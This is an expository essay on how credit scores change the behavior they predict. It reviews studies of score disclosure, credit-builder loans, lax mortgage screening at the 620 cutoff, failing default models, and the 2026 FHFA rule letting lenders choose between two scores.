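In June 2015, the student loan company Sallie Mae began showing customers their FICO scores on its website. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) describes an experiment that used the launch to study 406,994 borrowers. About nine in ten received quarterly emails saying their score was ready to view. The rest could see the same page but got no emails. Borrowers had to log in to see the score, which appeared next to two short reasons for it, such as a limited credit history.

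After a year, 17.5 percent of the people who got no emails had been at least 30 days late on an account in the previous six months. Among those who got the emails, the rate was 0.7 percentage points lower. Their average credit score was 0.7 points higher, on a base of 676, and the share scoring above 620 was slightly less than half a percentage point higher.

These averages include many people who ignored the emails. Fewer than half of the recipients opened even one in the first year, and the emails raised the share who looked at their score by only about 8 percentage points. Homonoff and colleagues calculate that if the emails worked only by getting people to look, then looking cut the chance of a late payment by 9 percentage points, or about half, and added 8.2 points to the score. That assumption may be wrong, since an email from a lender may also remind people that they owe it money.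 Borrowers who stopped getting emails after three quarters did no worse than those who kept getting them, so continued emails weren't necessary, but the first few could still have worked as reminders. The 0.7-point drop from sending the emails doesn't depend on the assumption.

The effect was strongest among people who started with scores from 600 to 638, whose late payments fell by 3.2 points. The average drop for everyone else was 0.4 points. People below 600 also had many late payments, but two thirds of their late accounts were already 90 or more days behind, compared with one third in the 600 to 638 group. A borrower who has missed one payment may be able to catch up within the month, while someone three months behind may not have the money.

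A survey of 3,511 of the borrowers suggests why the emails worked. Borrowers who got the emails were less likely to overestimate their own score, but no better at naming the actions that improve one. The share of their card limits that they used barely changed. So they seem to have found out that they were worse risks than they thought and paid more bills on time, rather than learning tricks for raising their scores. Fewer than one in a hundred borrowers answered the survey, so this is weak evidence about the whole group. It does fit another study that Homonoff and colleagues cite, in which several messages were sent to borrowers and only a warning that highlighted their low credit scores changed their behavior.

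The rise in scores was mostly earned, then, but it outlasted the change in behavior. The effect on late payments peaked after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant after two years, while the gain in scores stayed about the same. This is probably because a late payment stays on an American credit report for seven years. Someone who avoided one in 2016 still had a cleaner record in 2017, even if she had gone back to paying late. By then the people who got emails had slightly higher scores than the others without clearly being better payers, a loss of calibration that, at 0.7 points, was too small for any lender to notice. But the size of the response depended on how long ago people had started getting the emails. The original theory of performative prediction doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the same model always produces the same data.

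### Loans that exist to build a score

With a credit-builder loan, the customer makes payments before receiving the money. The St. Louis Community Credit Union puts $600 in a locked account, and the customer pays about $54 a month for a year. After each payment, the credit union releases $50. Completing the loan costs $48 in fees. Credit bureaus record it as an ordinary installment loan, so the fees buy the customer a record of payments.

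In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022) studied 1,531 members of the credit union who said they were interested. Staff encouraged a random half to open a loan on the spot and told the others to complete about 50 minutes of free online financial education first. Only six people started the course, and staff often waived it, but the extra step put people off. Within 18 months, 30 percent of the first group had taken a loan, compared with 12 percent of the second.

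People with easier access to the loans ended up with scores 1.9 points lower on average, with a standard error of 2.7, so there was no detectable average effect. But after six months, easier access had raised scores by about 15 points in the third of people with the least installment borrowing at the start, and lowered them by about 17 points in the third with the most. Easier access led only about 18 in every 100 people to take a loan, so the effect on those who did would be more than five times as large, or some 70 to 80 points for the group that gained.

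The people who lost points fell behind on their other debts. Their delinquency rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and little of that came from the credit-builder loan. The loan payment was $54, and borrowers got $50 of it back at once, but 64 percent of the whole sample had less than $54 in their accounts at the credit union. Burke and colleagues think some customers failed to foresee how tight money would be. The loan was meant to show that people can repay, but it made some of them fall behind, and their other lenders bore part of the cost.

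The group that gained showed no improvement in repayment. Its members became more likely to have both a card and an installment loan open, a mix that raises a FICO score. This looks like gaming, but the added history could equally have made their scores more accurate, because someone with hardly any installment history may have had a score that was too low for her actual risk.

The exact split deserves some caution because Burke and colleagues found it with a machine learning method that searches for groups with different responses. The evidence that responses differed was strong at six months, weaker at twelve and absent at eighteen. In a 2019 draft, they had instead divided people by whether they already had an installment loan, and the effects were +8 and −5 points, with standard errors of 6 and 3.

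Burke and colleagues' findings on whether the loans make the score a worse predictor changed between versions of their paper. In the 2019 draft, they reported no evidence of this. In the abstract of another working paper version, they reported suggestive evidence that the loans weakened the score's power to predict default in some cases. In the published article, they moved the question to an appendix and wrote that the data don't allow firm conclusions. The 2019 test, at least, used only about six months of repayment data.

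People who took a loan saw their scores rise by 11 points more than similar people who didn't. The loans had no effect on average, so the borrowers must have been improving anyway. Lenders can't see this, because on a credit report the loan looks like any other new installment debt, which they often take as a sign of higher risk. Burke and colleagues suggest that the credit bureaus give these loans their own category. But that would give people who weren't improving a reason to sign up too, and taking a loan might become a weaker sign of improvement.

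### When a bad record disappears

When a bankruptcy comes off an American credit report, the score rises by 10 to 15 points, according to two studies that Homonoff and colleagues cite. The person's finances don't change that day, so the removal is a good way to think about how a score affects someone, whether or not it is accurate.

One effect of a higher score is cheaper credit. According to one of the same two studies, among people with scores from 600 to 700, those with scores ten points higher have rates about a third of a percentage point lower on a new credit card. Suppose a woman's score rises from 620 to 630. On the illustrative points scale, her predicted default rate falls from 11.1 to 9.5 percent, or 1.6 percentage points. If each percentage point of interest adds 0.5 percentage points to her default risk, the cheaper card lowers that risk by about 0.17 percentage points. Lenders'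 response to the score would then produce roughly a tenth of the predicted improvement. If each point of interest added 1.1 points instead, the share would still be less than a quarter.

The rest is lost information, assuming that the old bankruptcy still helped predict default. If one in ten people with a score of 630 had a bankruptcy erased from their records, and each is 1.4 percentage points more likely to default than her score indicates, the default rate at 630 rises by 0.14 points. Lenders would charge the other nine more to cover the added defaults.

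Erasure also brings more credit, which may matter more than the price of credit. People whose bankruptcies expired opened more cards and carried higher balances. The American car loans suggest that larger debts cause more default, and the credit-builder loans in St. Louis suggest that even a small extra obligation can do so. But the harm in St. Louis fell on people who already had installment loans. People with few such loans became about 5 percentage points more likely to borrow from the credit union in other ways (standard error 2.7) and showed no rise in delinquency. More credit after erasure is probably dangerous for people who are already financially stretched and harmless or helpful for people whom lenders had been turning away.

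Erasing bad marks also changes how people behave before their own records are erased. In South Africa, each percentage point off the monthly interest rate on future loans cut default by about 4 percent, because clients had something to lose. Erasing marks sooner makes a clean record worth less, so some people would try less hard to keep one. It also gives people who have already defaulted a reason to start paying on time again, since they gain less from doing so while the mark remains.

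### Estimating the feedback gain

The price loop has two links. A higher predicted default rate leads lenders to charge more, and the higher charge leads to more default. Multiplying the links gives the feedback gain, which was 0.1 in the coin example:

gain = (rise in default per point of interest) × (rise in interest per point of predicted default)

The South African experiment puts the first link at 0.04, 0.5 or 1.1, depending on the assumptions above. The second link is how much the interest rate rises with predicted default. Burke and colleagues quote typical rates on a four-year new car loan from FICO's consumer calculator: 16.1 percent for scores of 500–589, about 14.6 percent for 590–619 and 10.2 percent for 620–659. On the illustrative points scale, people in the middle of those bands default 31.4, 14.0 and 8.1 percent of the time. From the lowest band to the highest, the interest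 rate falls by 5.9 points and predicted default by 23.3, or 0.25 points of interest per point of default. Between the upper two bands, the interest rate falls by 4.4 points and predicted default by 5.9, a ratio of 0.75.

| Score bands compared | Interest per point of predicted default | Gain if a point of interest adds 0.04 points of default | Gain if it adds 0.5 | Gain if it adds 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
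| 500–589 and 620–659 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 590–619 and 620–659 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

These figures are illustrative, because they combine a response measured in South Africa in 2003 with American car loan prices from 2021, using an invented points scale, and the two links don't measure default in quite the same way. Still, every gain is below one, so the price loop alone would settle. At a gain of 0.13, a one-point error in predicted default would grow to a difference of about 1.15 points. At 0.38 it would grow to 1.6, and at 0.83 to nearly 6.

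If a score maker refits every two years, the loop's distance from its steady state falls to less than a thousandth of its starting value in 8 years when the gain is 0.13, 16 years when it is 0.38, and 76 years when it is 0.83. The highest gain requires both the strongest response the experiment allows and the steepest part of the price schedule, so it probably doesn't describe car lending as a whole. But it is close enough to one that we can't rule out instability in parts of the market where borrowers are poorer than average or prices rise faster.

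For mortgages, the first link is stronger than for car loans and the second is much weaker. One point of interest adds about 10 percent to the payment on a 30-year loan at around 7 percent, five times as much as on the car loan, so the middle estimate of the first link rises to 2.5 points of default per point of interest. For the second link, Hu and colleagues found that, among home buyers who had stayed in their band, near-prime buyers paid only a quarter of a point less interest than subprime buyers, although 7.7 percent of near-prime buyers and 24.4 percent of subprime buyers fell seriously behind within a year. That is 0.015 points of interest per point of default, and multiplying the two links gives a gain of about 0.04. Lenders handled most of the difference in risk by refusing people, which doesn't show up in interest rates.

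The estimate also leaves out how people respond to learning their scores. Homonoff and colleagues found that learning them reduces late payments, especially just below and around 620. This effect would lower the gain and could make it negative for some borrowers. Their experiment can't show by how much, because it varied whether people heard about their scores, and measuring the gain requires knowing how the same people would have behaved with different scores.

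Even when the average gain is below one, the gain at a cutoff can be much larger. Suppose a car lender charges 14.6 percent interest at a score of 619 and 10.2 percent at 620. The predicted default rates at those scores differ by 0.17 percentage points. If each extra point of interest raises the default rate by 0.5 points, the higher interest rate would add 2.2 points, about thirteen times the predicted difference. The lender's overall data would barely show this, because few people score exactly 619 or 620. But if only the interest rate changed at the cutoff, people just below it should default noticeably more often than people just above it.

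## Lenders who rely on the score and check less

Lenders use credit scores to decide how closely to examine an applicant, as well as what interest rate to charge. If Ana's score is 615, the lender spends two days reviewing her application, but at 621 it may approve her within the hour, even if her finances are no better. The lender will then make some loans that a detailed review would have stopped, and some of those borrowers will default.

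Lenders check applicants with lower scores more closely, which keeps some of the riskiest from borrowing. Checking therefore pushes default in the opposite direction from pricing, and in the coin example it would make ε negative. It changes who gets a loan but not each borrower's own chance of repaying, so the default rate at a given score can rise simply because lenders trust the score more and check less.

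### When a closer look pays

Economists divide what a lender knows into hard and soft information. Hard information, such as the credit score, the loan size and the price of the house, fits in a data file, and a stranger can verify it. Soft information is what a loan officer picks up but can't easily pass on, such as the impression that a borrower's employer is about to cut jobs. Investors who buy a pool of mortgages receive only the hard information, so the price they pay can depend only on that.

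Suppose a detailed review costs the lender $1,000 and exposes half of the applicants who would default, and each default costs whoever holds the loan $18,000. If an applicant's chance of default is p, the review pays for itself when

p × 0.5 × 18,000 > 1,000

This means a p above 11.1 percent, the default rate at 620 on the earlier illustrative points scale. A lender that keeps all its loans would review everyone below 620 and nobody else. If the lender sells some loans and bears only a share k of the losses, the review pays when p is above 1 ÷ (9k).

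| Share of losses the lender bears | Default risk at which a review starts to pay | Lender reviews applicants scoring below |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.1% | 620 |
| Three quarters | 14.8% | 601 |
| Half | 22.2% | 572 |
| A quarter | 44.4% | 513 |
| A tenth | Never | Nobody |

Of applicants who score 600, 15.0 percent would default. A lender that keeps its loans reviews these applicants and refuses half of those who would default, so 8.1 percent of its borrowers default. A lender that bears half the losses skips the review, and 15.0 percent of its borrowers default, even though the applicants and the formula are the same. Investors who understand this will pay less for the loans, but the lower price doesn't lead the lender to review applicants, because it couldn't prove to investors that it had.

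### Loans on either side of 620

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, looked for this effect in more than a million American subprime mortgages that lenders made from 2001 to 2006 and sold to private investors. The borrowers had given little or no proof of their income. Keys and colleagues argue that investors had adopted the 620 cutoff from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and bought loans at or above it more readily. A lender could then expect to sell a loan at 620 more easily than one at 619, although the two borrowers were nearly identical and about as many people had one score as the other.

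They fitted a smooth curve to the loans on each side of 620 and measured the gap between the curves at 620. The table shows this gap for the number of loans and for the share of loan dollars at least 60 days late, or in foreclosure, 10 to 15 months after the loans began.

| Year of the loan | Jump in loans at 620 | Average loans at each score | Jump in default at 620 (percentage points) | Average default rate |
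|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 37 | 117 | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 2002 | 124 | 177 | 1.0 | 5.1% |
| 2003 | 355 | 413 | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| 2004 | 737 | 831 | 1.3 | 4.9% |
| 2005 | 1,722 | 1,148 | 2.3 | 7.8% |
| 2006 | 1,716 | 903 | 4.4 | 15.5% |

The difference in defaults could easily be zero for 2001 and is borderline for 2004. In the other years, people with slightly higher scores clearly defaulted more. Keys and colleagues also compared loans at 620–624 with loans at 615–619. After adjusting for the interest rate and other terms, they found that the higher-scoring group defaulted 10 to 25 percent more often. On the illustrative points scale, a score five points higher should go with a default rate about 8 percent lower.

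Lenders did not charge for the extra risk. In 2005, the average interest rate was 8.2 percent and differed by only 0.09 percentage points between the two sides of the 620 line. The size of the loan relative to the house's value also barely changed. Since the borrowers and terms looked alike on paper, Keys and colleagues concluded that the extra risk came from things not recorded there, which lenders had checked less above 620 because they expected to sell the loans.

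Loans with full proof of income and assets gave this some support. Lenders used a cutoff score of 600 for these loans. The number of loans roughly doubled there as well, but the default rate showed no clear jump, perhaps because the documents left less for a loan officer to find out.

Weak borrowers near 620 could have produced the same pattern by gaming their scores to get just over it. Keys and colleagues tried to rule this out using a change in state law. Georgia and New Jersey briefly made buyers of mortgages liable for certain abuses by the original lenders, then softened the rules. The earlier pattern of defaults around 620 returned within six months after the rules were softened, and Fair Isaac says that deliberately raising a score takes three to six months. This is weak evidence, because some borrowers could have raised their scores in that time, and those who simply wait for a quarter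 when their score is high don't need time to raise it.

### A line that lenders already used

The hypothetical lender that keeps all its loans also reviews an applicant at 619 and approves one at 620 without review. Its default rate would jump from 6.0 percent just below 620 to 11.1 percent at 620, even though it sells no loans. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argue that the real jump at 620 arose in much the same way. In their model, a review has a fixed cost because a partial interview is of little use, so the best policy is to review applicants fully below some score and not at all above it.

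They trace the 620 line to Freddie Mac's 1995 instructions on how closely to review applicants, which Fannie Mae soon matched. Contracts required lenders who sold loans to the two companies to follow this guidance. The companies also built the line into their underwriting software, which either approves an application or refers it to a person, and is more likely to refer an applicant who scores 619 than one who scores 620. Lenders used the same software for loans that they kept or sold to other buyers. An exhibit in the Keys paper also fits this account. In it, a subprime lender said on its website that every loan below 620 got a second review, with no exceptions.

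The two explanations differ over whether lenders sold a larger share of their loans just above 620. Keys and colleagues' main data contain only loans that lenders sold, so they can't show whether this happened. If twice as many sold loans appear at 620 as at 619, lenders may have sold a larger share of the loans they made, or they may have made more loans. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also include the loans lenders kept, covering about 14.5 million mortgages from 2003 to 2007 and 3.4 million from 2008 and early 2009.

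| Loans | Change in number at 620 | Default rate just below 620 | Jump in default (points) | Share sold just below 620 | Jump in share sold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007, small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | +36% | 23.2% | +3.3 | 93.5% | −0.6 |
| 2003–2007, too large for them | +84% | 31.2% | +3.4 | 80.7% | +2.0 |
| 2003–2007, little proof of income | +54% | 22.4% | +7.9 | 91.7% | −0.9 |
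| 2003–2007, full proof of income | +34% | 25.2% | +0.9 | 93.4% | −0.4 |
| 2008–2009, all | +45% | 13.4% | +0.7 | 97.4% | +0.2 |

Default here means falling more than 60 days behind within three years, or within 18 months for the last row. In every group, the number of loans and the default rate jumped at a score of 620, while the share of loans that lenders sold barely moved and sometimes fell. The share sold rose clearly only for loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that two-point rise is too small to change a lender's incentives much when it already sells four loans in five. The 0.2-point rise for 2008–2009 could easily be zero.

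Bubb and Kaufman applied the Keys paper's method to loans that lenders had kept, to show how it could mislead. At a score of 620, the number of kept loans jumped by about 41 percent and their default rate rose by 6.5 points. By the same reasoning, this would show that keeping loans makes lenders careless. The simpler explanation is that lenders approved more people above 620 and checked them less, whether they planned to sell the loans or keep them.

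The timing also counts against the idea that private securitizers' buying rule caused the jump in the number of loans at 620. These securitizers issued $1,146 billion of mortgage bonds in 2006 and only $58 billion in 2008, but the jump was largest in 2009 and 2010.

The state laws don't settle the question in favor of the Keys paper either. If easier sales caused careless lending, default should have jumped at 620 when the laws were not in force and stayed level when they were. Keys and colleagues found no jump in Georgia and New Jersey without the laws, and lower default above 620 with them. The laws also restricted risky loans directly, which would cut defaults whether or not lenders could sell their loans. Bubb and Kaufman compared the two states with their neighbors and found that the share of loans sold didn't fall, with estimated increases of half a point or less.

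Keys, Seru and Vig, three of the four economists behind the 620 study, replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012). Using data on both sold and kept loans, they found that loan sales affected lenders' checking in one part of the market, subprime loans with little proof of income. They pointed to both the share of loans sold and the time a lender had to wait before selling. In an earlier draft, they argued that mixing subprime loans with the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought had hidden the effect.

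Bubb and Kaufman found that the two markets overlapped, since at least 18 percent of the smaller loans had belonged at different times to one of the two companies and to a private buyer. They also doubted that the waiting time was a cause. The draft reported a 1.9-month difference in waiting time at 620, later corrected to 1.1, and Bubb and Kaufman found 0.6 for similar loans. In the group where they found the longest delay, about 0.7 months, only 0.63 percent of loans near the line defaulted during the extra time, compared with 31.2 percent over three years.

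Bubb and Kaufman make the stronger case about what caused the jump at 620. The share of loans sold distinguishes the two explanations, and for most loans it did not rise at 620. But both sides agree that lenders checked less above that score. Lenders were less likely to ask for proof of income there, which is a direct sign of lighter checking. This also weakens any test limited to loans with little proof of income, because the lender's decision about how much to check determines which loans are in the sample.

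Among the smaller loans, default rose from 23.2 to 26.5 percent at the 620 line, about as much as a ten-point drop in score would cause on the illustrative points scale. For loans with little proof of income, the equivalent drop is about 24 points. A one-point difference in score thus greatly changed who got a loan, and the average borrower at 620 repaid less well than the average borrower at 619. This counts against the claim that similar models always produce similar data, at least for people near a cutoff. Some borrowers may also have helped to create the jump. Among government-insured loans in 2008 and 2009, far more people had a score of exactly 620 or 660 than of the scores on either side, and Bubb and Kaufman suggest that people with lower scores may wait until they reach a line before applying.

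### Loan sales away from the line

Loan sales could still have made lenders careless, even if the 620 cutoff is the wrong place to look for evidence. Bubb and Kaufman say the question remains open. Choi and Kim (2020), in *Does Securitization Weaken Screening Incentives?*, tested it without using a credit score cutoff. When the private market for mortgage bonds collapsed at the end of 2007, lenders could no longer easily sell loans above the size limit for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but they could still sell loans below it.

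Choi and Kim measured how carefully a lender checked an application by how long the lender took to process it. After the collapse, lenders spent significantly more time on loans above the limit than on those below it. The gap widened more at banks with less capital and at banks that relied more on making loans in order to sell them.

This is better evidence that selling a loan weakens checking, because lenders changed their behavior when loans became hard to sell, and the change was larger at banks that had relied more on sales. House prices were also falling at the end of 2007, which might have made lenders more cautious, particularly about large loans. Longer processing times could also reflect a shortage of staff. But neither explanation obviously predicts a bigger change at the banks that had sold the most.

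### A default model that stopped working

If lenders check less, a model that predicts default from hard information alone will start to underestimate it, since borrowers will be worse risks than their records suggest. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) looked for this effect in subprime mortgages that lenders made and sold between 1997 and 2006.

Their theory gives two reasons why loans would get worse. It assumes that applicants with the same score can be strong, ordinary or weak risks, and that only a costly review can tell them apart. The lender needs the review mainly for people whose hard information is middling, because a very good or very bad record already settles the decision. A lender that does the review offers strong applicants a lower rate, charges ordinary ones more and refuses weak ones. A lender that skips it offers everyone the ordinary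 rate, so strong applicants go elsewhere for a better deal and weak ones get loans.

Suppose 100 people have the same score. Thirty are strong risks with a 5 percent chance of default, fifty are ordinary with 10 percent, and twenty are weak with 40 percent. A lender that reviews them all lends to the eighty strong and ordinary risks and sees 6.5 defaults on average, or 8.1 percent. A lender that doesn't review them lends to the seventy ordinary and weak risks and sees 13 defaults on average, or 18.6 percent. An analyst who fitted a model to the first lender's loans would predict fewer than half of the second lender's defaults.

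Lenders who review applicants charge different interest rates to people with the same score. If they stop reviewing applicants, the theory predicts that rates will depend almost entirely on what the data file contains. Rajan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in subprime interest rates the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value could explain. The share rose from 3 percent in 1997 to almost 50 percent by 2006. Among borrowers with the same score, the spread of rates also narrowed over time, most of all at low scores, where a loan officer's judgment should matter most.

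Lenders had only begun to use credit scores for mortgages in the mid-1990s, so part of the rise may reflect lenders learning to price by score, which they could do while still collecting other information. Rates may also have narrowed because loans became more standardized, but the pattern remained when Rajan and colleagues controlled for the standardization of other loan terms. Still, interest rates are indirect evidence of how much work loan officers did, and defaults matter more.

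Rajan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold a relatively small share of subprime mortgages, and used it to predict defaults on loans made from 2001 onward, when they sold much more. The model predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as the share of loans sold went up.

They then checked where the model's errors were largest. If lenders had stopped gathering soft information, the model should do worst for the borrowers for whom that information is most useful. The errors did grow as credit scores fell and as loans got larger relative to the value of the house, and they were smaller for borrowers who had fully documented their income, jobs and assets. These patterns are harder to explain by a general economic decline, although a decline could also hit borrowers with low scores and little equity hardest.

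As a further test, they fitted a model to part of the early period and used it to predict defaults on loans made in 1999 and 2000 with little proof of income. The errors averaged about zero. The method could therefore work for later loans when lenders had not changed their behavior, even though the 2001 recession came while those loans were still young.

The main competing explanation for the error is house prices. Rajan and colleagues refitted their model on a rolling window of more recent loans and added the change in statewide house prices over the two years after each loan began. Even with those price changes, which no forecaster could have known in advance, about half of the error remained.

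### Models that failed after the boom

Kiefer and Mayock (2020) doubt that loan sales to private investors explain why the models failed. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation working paper, they note that earlier tests covered only loans sold to private investors, and that most of those loans were high-risk. In one of those tests, a model fitted to subprime loans from 2003 predicted about 40 percent too few defaults on loans from 2006.

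Kiefer and Mayock used a much broader set of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including loans that lenders had kept and loans in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac pools. They fitted models to loans from one period and tested them on loans from others. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell 90 days behind or worse within two years. They tried logistic regression and a random forest, a machine learning method that averages many decision trees.

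Both methods could be very inaccurate on loans from other years, even after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. So something other than the growth of private loan sales must be able to make a default model inaccurate. Kiefer and Mayock think it is the changing link between what a lender knows when it makes a loan and what happens to the borrower afterward. A mortgage that is large relative to the house's value is fairly safe if prices then rise and dangerous if they fall, but the lender has the same data in both cases. They cite survey evidence that households' expectations of house prices matched what happened from 2003 to 2006, then diverged from it sharply in 2007.

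Mixing loans from good and bad years in the data made logistic regression more reliable but did little for the random forest, so a more flexible method was no protection. This matters for lenders that want to fully automate underwriting, since they would have no loan officer to notice that the model had become unreliable.

These results weaken the case that loan sales were necessary for the failure, but loan sales may still have contributed to it before 2008, since the same failure can have different causes at different times. Lenders also kept selling loans in the later period. In Bubb and Kaufman's data for 2008 and early 2009, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and other government-backed buyers held about 95 percent of loans within six months. But the buyers had changed. Keys, Piskorski and colleagues, in a history of mortgage finance during the boom and bust, describe how Fannie Mae and Freddie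 Mac began to require higher scores, smaller loans relative to house values, and full proof of income and assets. These rules left lenders less room to skip their checks, so the failures after 2008 probably owe more to the economy.

The fall in house prices clearly caused much of the damage in the crisis itself. Keys, Piskorski and colleagues found that foreclosures were concentrated in states where prices had soared and then collapsed. By the middle of 2010, 14 percent of mortgages in Florida were in foreclosure. Prices had moved much less in Denver than in Miami, and Colorado had comparatively few foreclosures.

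### Changing what goes into the model

A lender can also make a model less accurate by giving it false information. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl studied a bank that made its decisions from hard information alone and rewarded loan officers for the amount they lent. An officer whose applicant fell short of the cutoff could change the entries and run the score again. Officers did this more often when an applicant was close to the cutoff, and when the bank moved the cutoff, the extra attempts shifted to the new one. Borrowers who needed more attempts were also more likely to default, which suggests that the officers weren't only correcting typing mistakes.

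This bank took away its loan officers' discretion to prevent poor judgment, but that left them only one way to get a loan approved, which was to change the numbers. Anyone who later refitted the formula would be using the altered numbers, so income, for instance, would appear to predict repayment less well than it does.

Whole banks can face a similar temptation. Under the international Basel II rules, a bank may use its own risk models to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) it must hold. A lower predicted default rate lets the bank hold less. Rajan and colleagues warned that market participants' actions could undermine such rules.

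Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the change in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. They found that banks' own models systematically understated the risk of the loans they covered, and that banks with more to gain understated it more. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans than on similar ones outside the new system. This suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk when they set prices, even though the figures they gave regulators didn't reflect it.

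### Which part of the failure was adaptation

Rajan and colleagues' test with house prices is the best available starting point. About half of their model's error disappeared when they accounted for prices and used more recent loans, so at most about half can confidently be attributed to changes in lenders' behavior. Prices may also explain some of the remaining half, because a statewide average understates the fall in the worst-hit cities, and those cities may have had more of the riskiest loans.

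Careless lending may also have caused some of the damage that the test assigns to prices. Easier lending increased the demand for houses during the boom, and Keys, Piskorski and colleagues note that these developments could reinforce each other. If careless lending helped to push prices up, it was also partly responsible for their fall.

The loans from 2001 to 2004 give a clearer answer because house prices were rising. Rising prices usually make default less likely, since a borrower in trouble can sell the house or refinance, so a model fitted to earlier loans should have predicted too many defaults, but it predicted too few. Lenders had kept using the same kind of score, and as they came to rely on it, the default rate for a given score and loan size went up. This is the best evidence in the credit record against the claim that the same model always produces the same data.

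That change damaged the score's calibration, but it could have left the ranking of borrowers largely intact. Bhardwaj and Sengupta found that the ranking did largely hold once they accounted for the terms of each loan.

Lenders were adapting partly to the opportunity to sell loans, which the score alone did not create. But investors could hardly have bought thousands of mortgages from strangers without some number to judge them by. Scores made loans easier to sell, selling loans gave lenders less reason to check borrowers, and less checking made scores less informative about repayment. Lenders and investors could treat the score as reliable because lenders had once made checks that it didn't record.

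The companies that rated mortgage bonds eventually refit their models. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without proof of income by about 60 percent. By 2008, private investors had almost stopped buying new mortgages, so the corrected model had hardly any new loans to rate.

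## What happens when lenders can choose between two scores

Subprime lenders adapted to credit scores by checking borrowers less. Since 2026, lenders who sell mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have also been able to adapt by choosing which score to use. Someone like Ana, who scores 615 on one formula, might score 640 on another, and her lender can now use the 640 to price the loan.

### The rule

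*Credit Scores* (Federal Housing Finance Agency, 2026) gives the history of this choice. A 2018 law required the agency (FHFA), which regulates both companies, to set up a process for approving newer scores. In 2022, FHFA approved FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 and planned to make lenders deliver both on every loan. On July 8, 2025, it announced that for an interim period lenders would instead choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan.

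The lender must use the same model for everyone who signs the loan. A lender that looks at scores from two models can submit scores from only one. FHFA said in 2025 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would not accept scores from more than one model on a loan "for the time being."

A limited group of lenders started in spring 2026, and the companies opened the choice to all approved lenders on September 9. When a lender sells a loan, it pays a fee that is a percentage of the loan, and it usually recovers the fee from the borrower through the interest rate. The fee mostly falls in steps of 20 points of credit score. In Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026), dated September 9, VantageScore loans had their own table, and a borrower needed 20 more points to get the same fee. On September 30 the companies aligned the fees, so both models now share one price table.

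Suppose a home buyer with a Classic FICO score of 690 and a VantageScore of 715 borrows $300,000, which is 80 percent of the house's value. On September 9 the fee was 1.75 percent, or $5,250, whichever score the lender used. If the common table uses the old Classic FICO fees, the lender can now report the 715 and pay 1.375 percent, or $4,125.

The choice of score probably affects prices more than approvals. In November 2025, Fannie Mae dropped its minimum credit score of 620 for loans that go through its underwriting software, though lenders can still set their own cutoffs.

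### The higher of two scores

In *"Lender choice" introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting*, Glowacki, Huff and Ludden (2025), actuaries at Milliman, estimated how the choice would change the default rate associated with a given score. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had published historical VantageScores for loans they held, so the actuaries had both scores for 45.2 million mortgages from 2013 to 2023, with repayment records up to early 2025. They gave each loan the higher of its two scores and counted it as a default if the borrower had ever fallen 90 days behind.

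They assumed that lenders would always use the higher score because lenders compete on interest rates and a higher score means a lower rate. Checking both scores also costs little, since the credit bureaus had said they would include a free VantageScore with each FICO score a lender bought.

The average Classic FICO score was 755, the average VantageScore was 765, and the average of each borrower's higher score was 775. Taking the higher score therefore adds an average of 20 points to Classic FICO and 10 to VantageScore. This means a borrower's two scores differ by about 30 points on average, in either direction, which is wider than most price bands.

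| Score band | Default rate by Classic FICO | Default rate by VantageScore 4.0 | Default rate by the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 640 | 13.6% | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| 640–659 | 11.3% | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| 660–679 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% |
| 680–699 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| 700–719 | 5.5% | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| 720–739 | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| 740–759 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| 760–779 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
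| 780 and above | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| All loans | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

From 640 to 759, either score used alone gives much the same default rate in each band. Using the higher of the two scores gives rates about 30 percent above those for Classic FICO. The bottom row doesn't change, because these are the same loans with the same repayment, only sorted into different bands.

The actuaries traced the moves in and out of the 680–699 band.

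| Loans | Number | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| **In the band by Classic FICO** | 2,974,173 | 7.1% |
| Left, with a VantageScore of 700–719 | 633,782 | 6.8% |
| Left, with a VantageScore of 720–739 | 494,696 | 5.5% |
| Left, with a VantageScore of 740–759 | 252,645 | 4.9% |
| Left, with a VantageScore of 760–779 | 159,068 | 4.4% |
| Left, with a VantageScore of 780 or more | 239,339 | 3.3% |
| Stayed, with a VantageScore below 700 | 1,194,643 | 9.6% |
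| Entered, with a Classic FICO score of 660–679 | 340,792 | 8.9% |
| Entered, with a Classic FICO score of 640–659 | 193,468 | 9.8% |
| Entered, with a Classic FICO score below 640 | 90,579 | 10.2% |
| **In the band by the higher score** | 1,819,482 | 9.5% |

Three in five loans left the band, and those loans had a default rate of only 5.5 percent. Their departure alone would have raised the band's default rate from 7.1 to 9.6 percent. The 625,000 loans that entered had a rate of 9.3 percent, which was higher than the old band's rate but slightly lower than that of the loans that stayed. The departure of safer borrowers therefore explains the whole rise.

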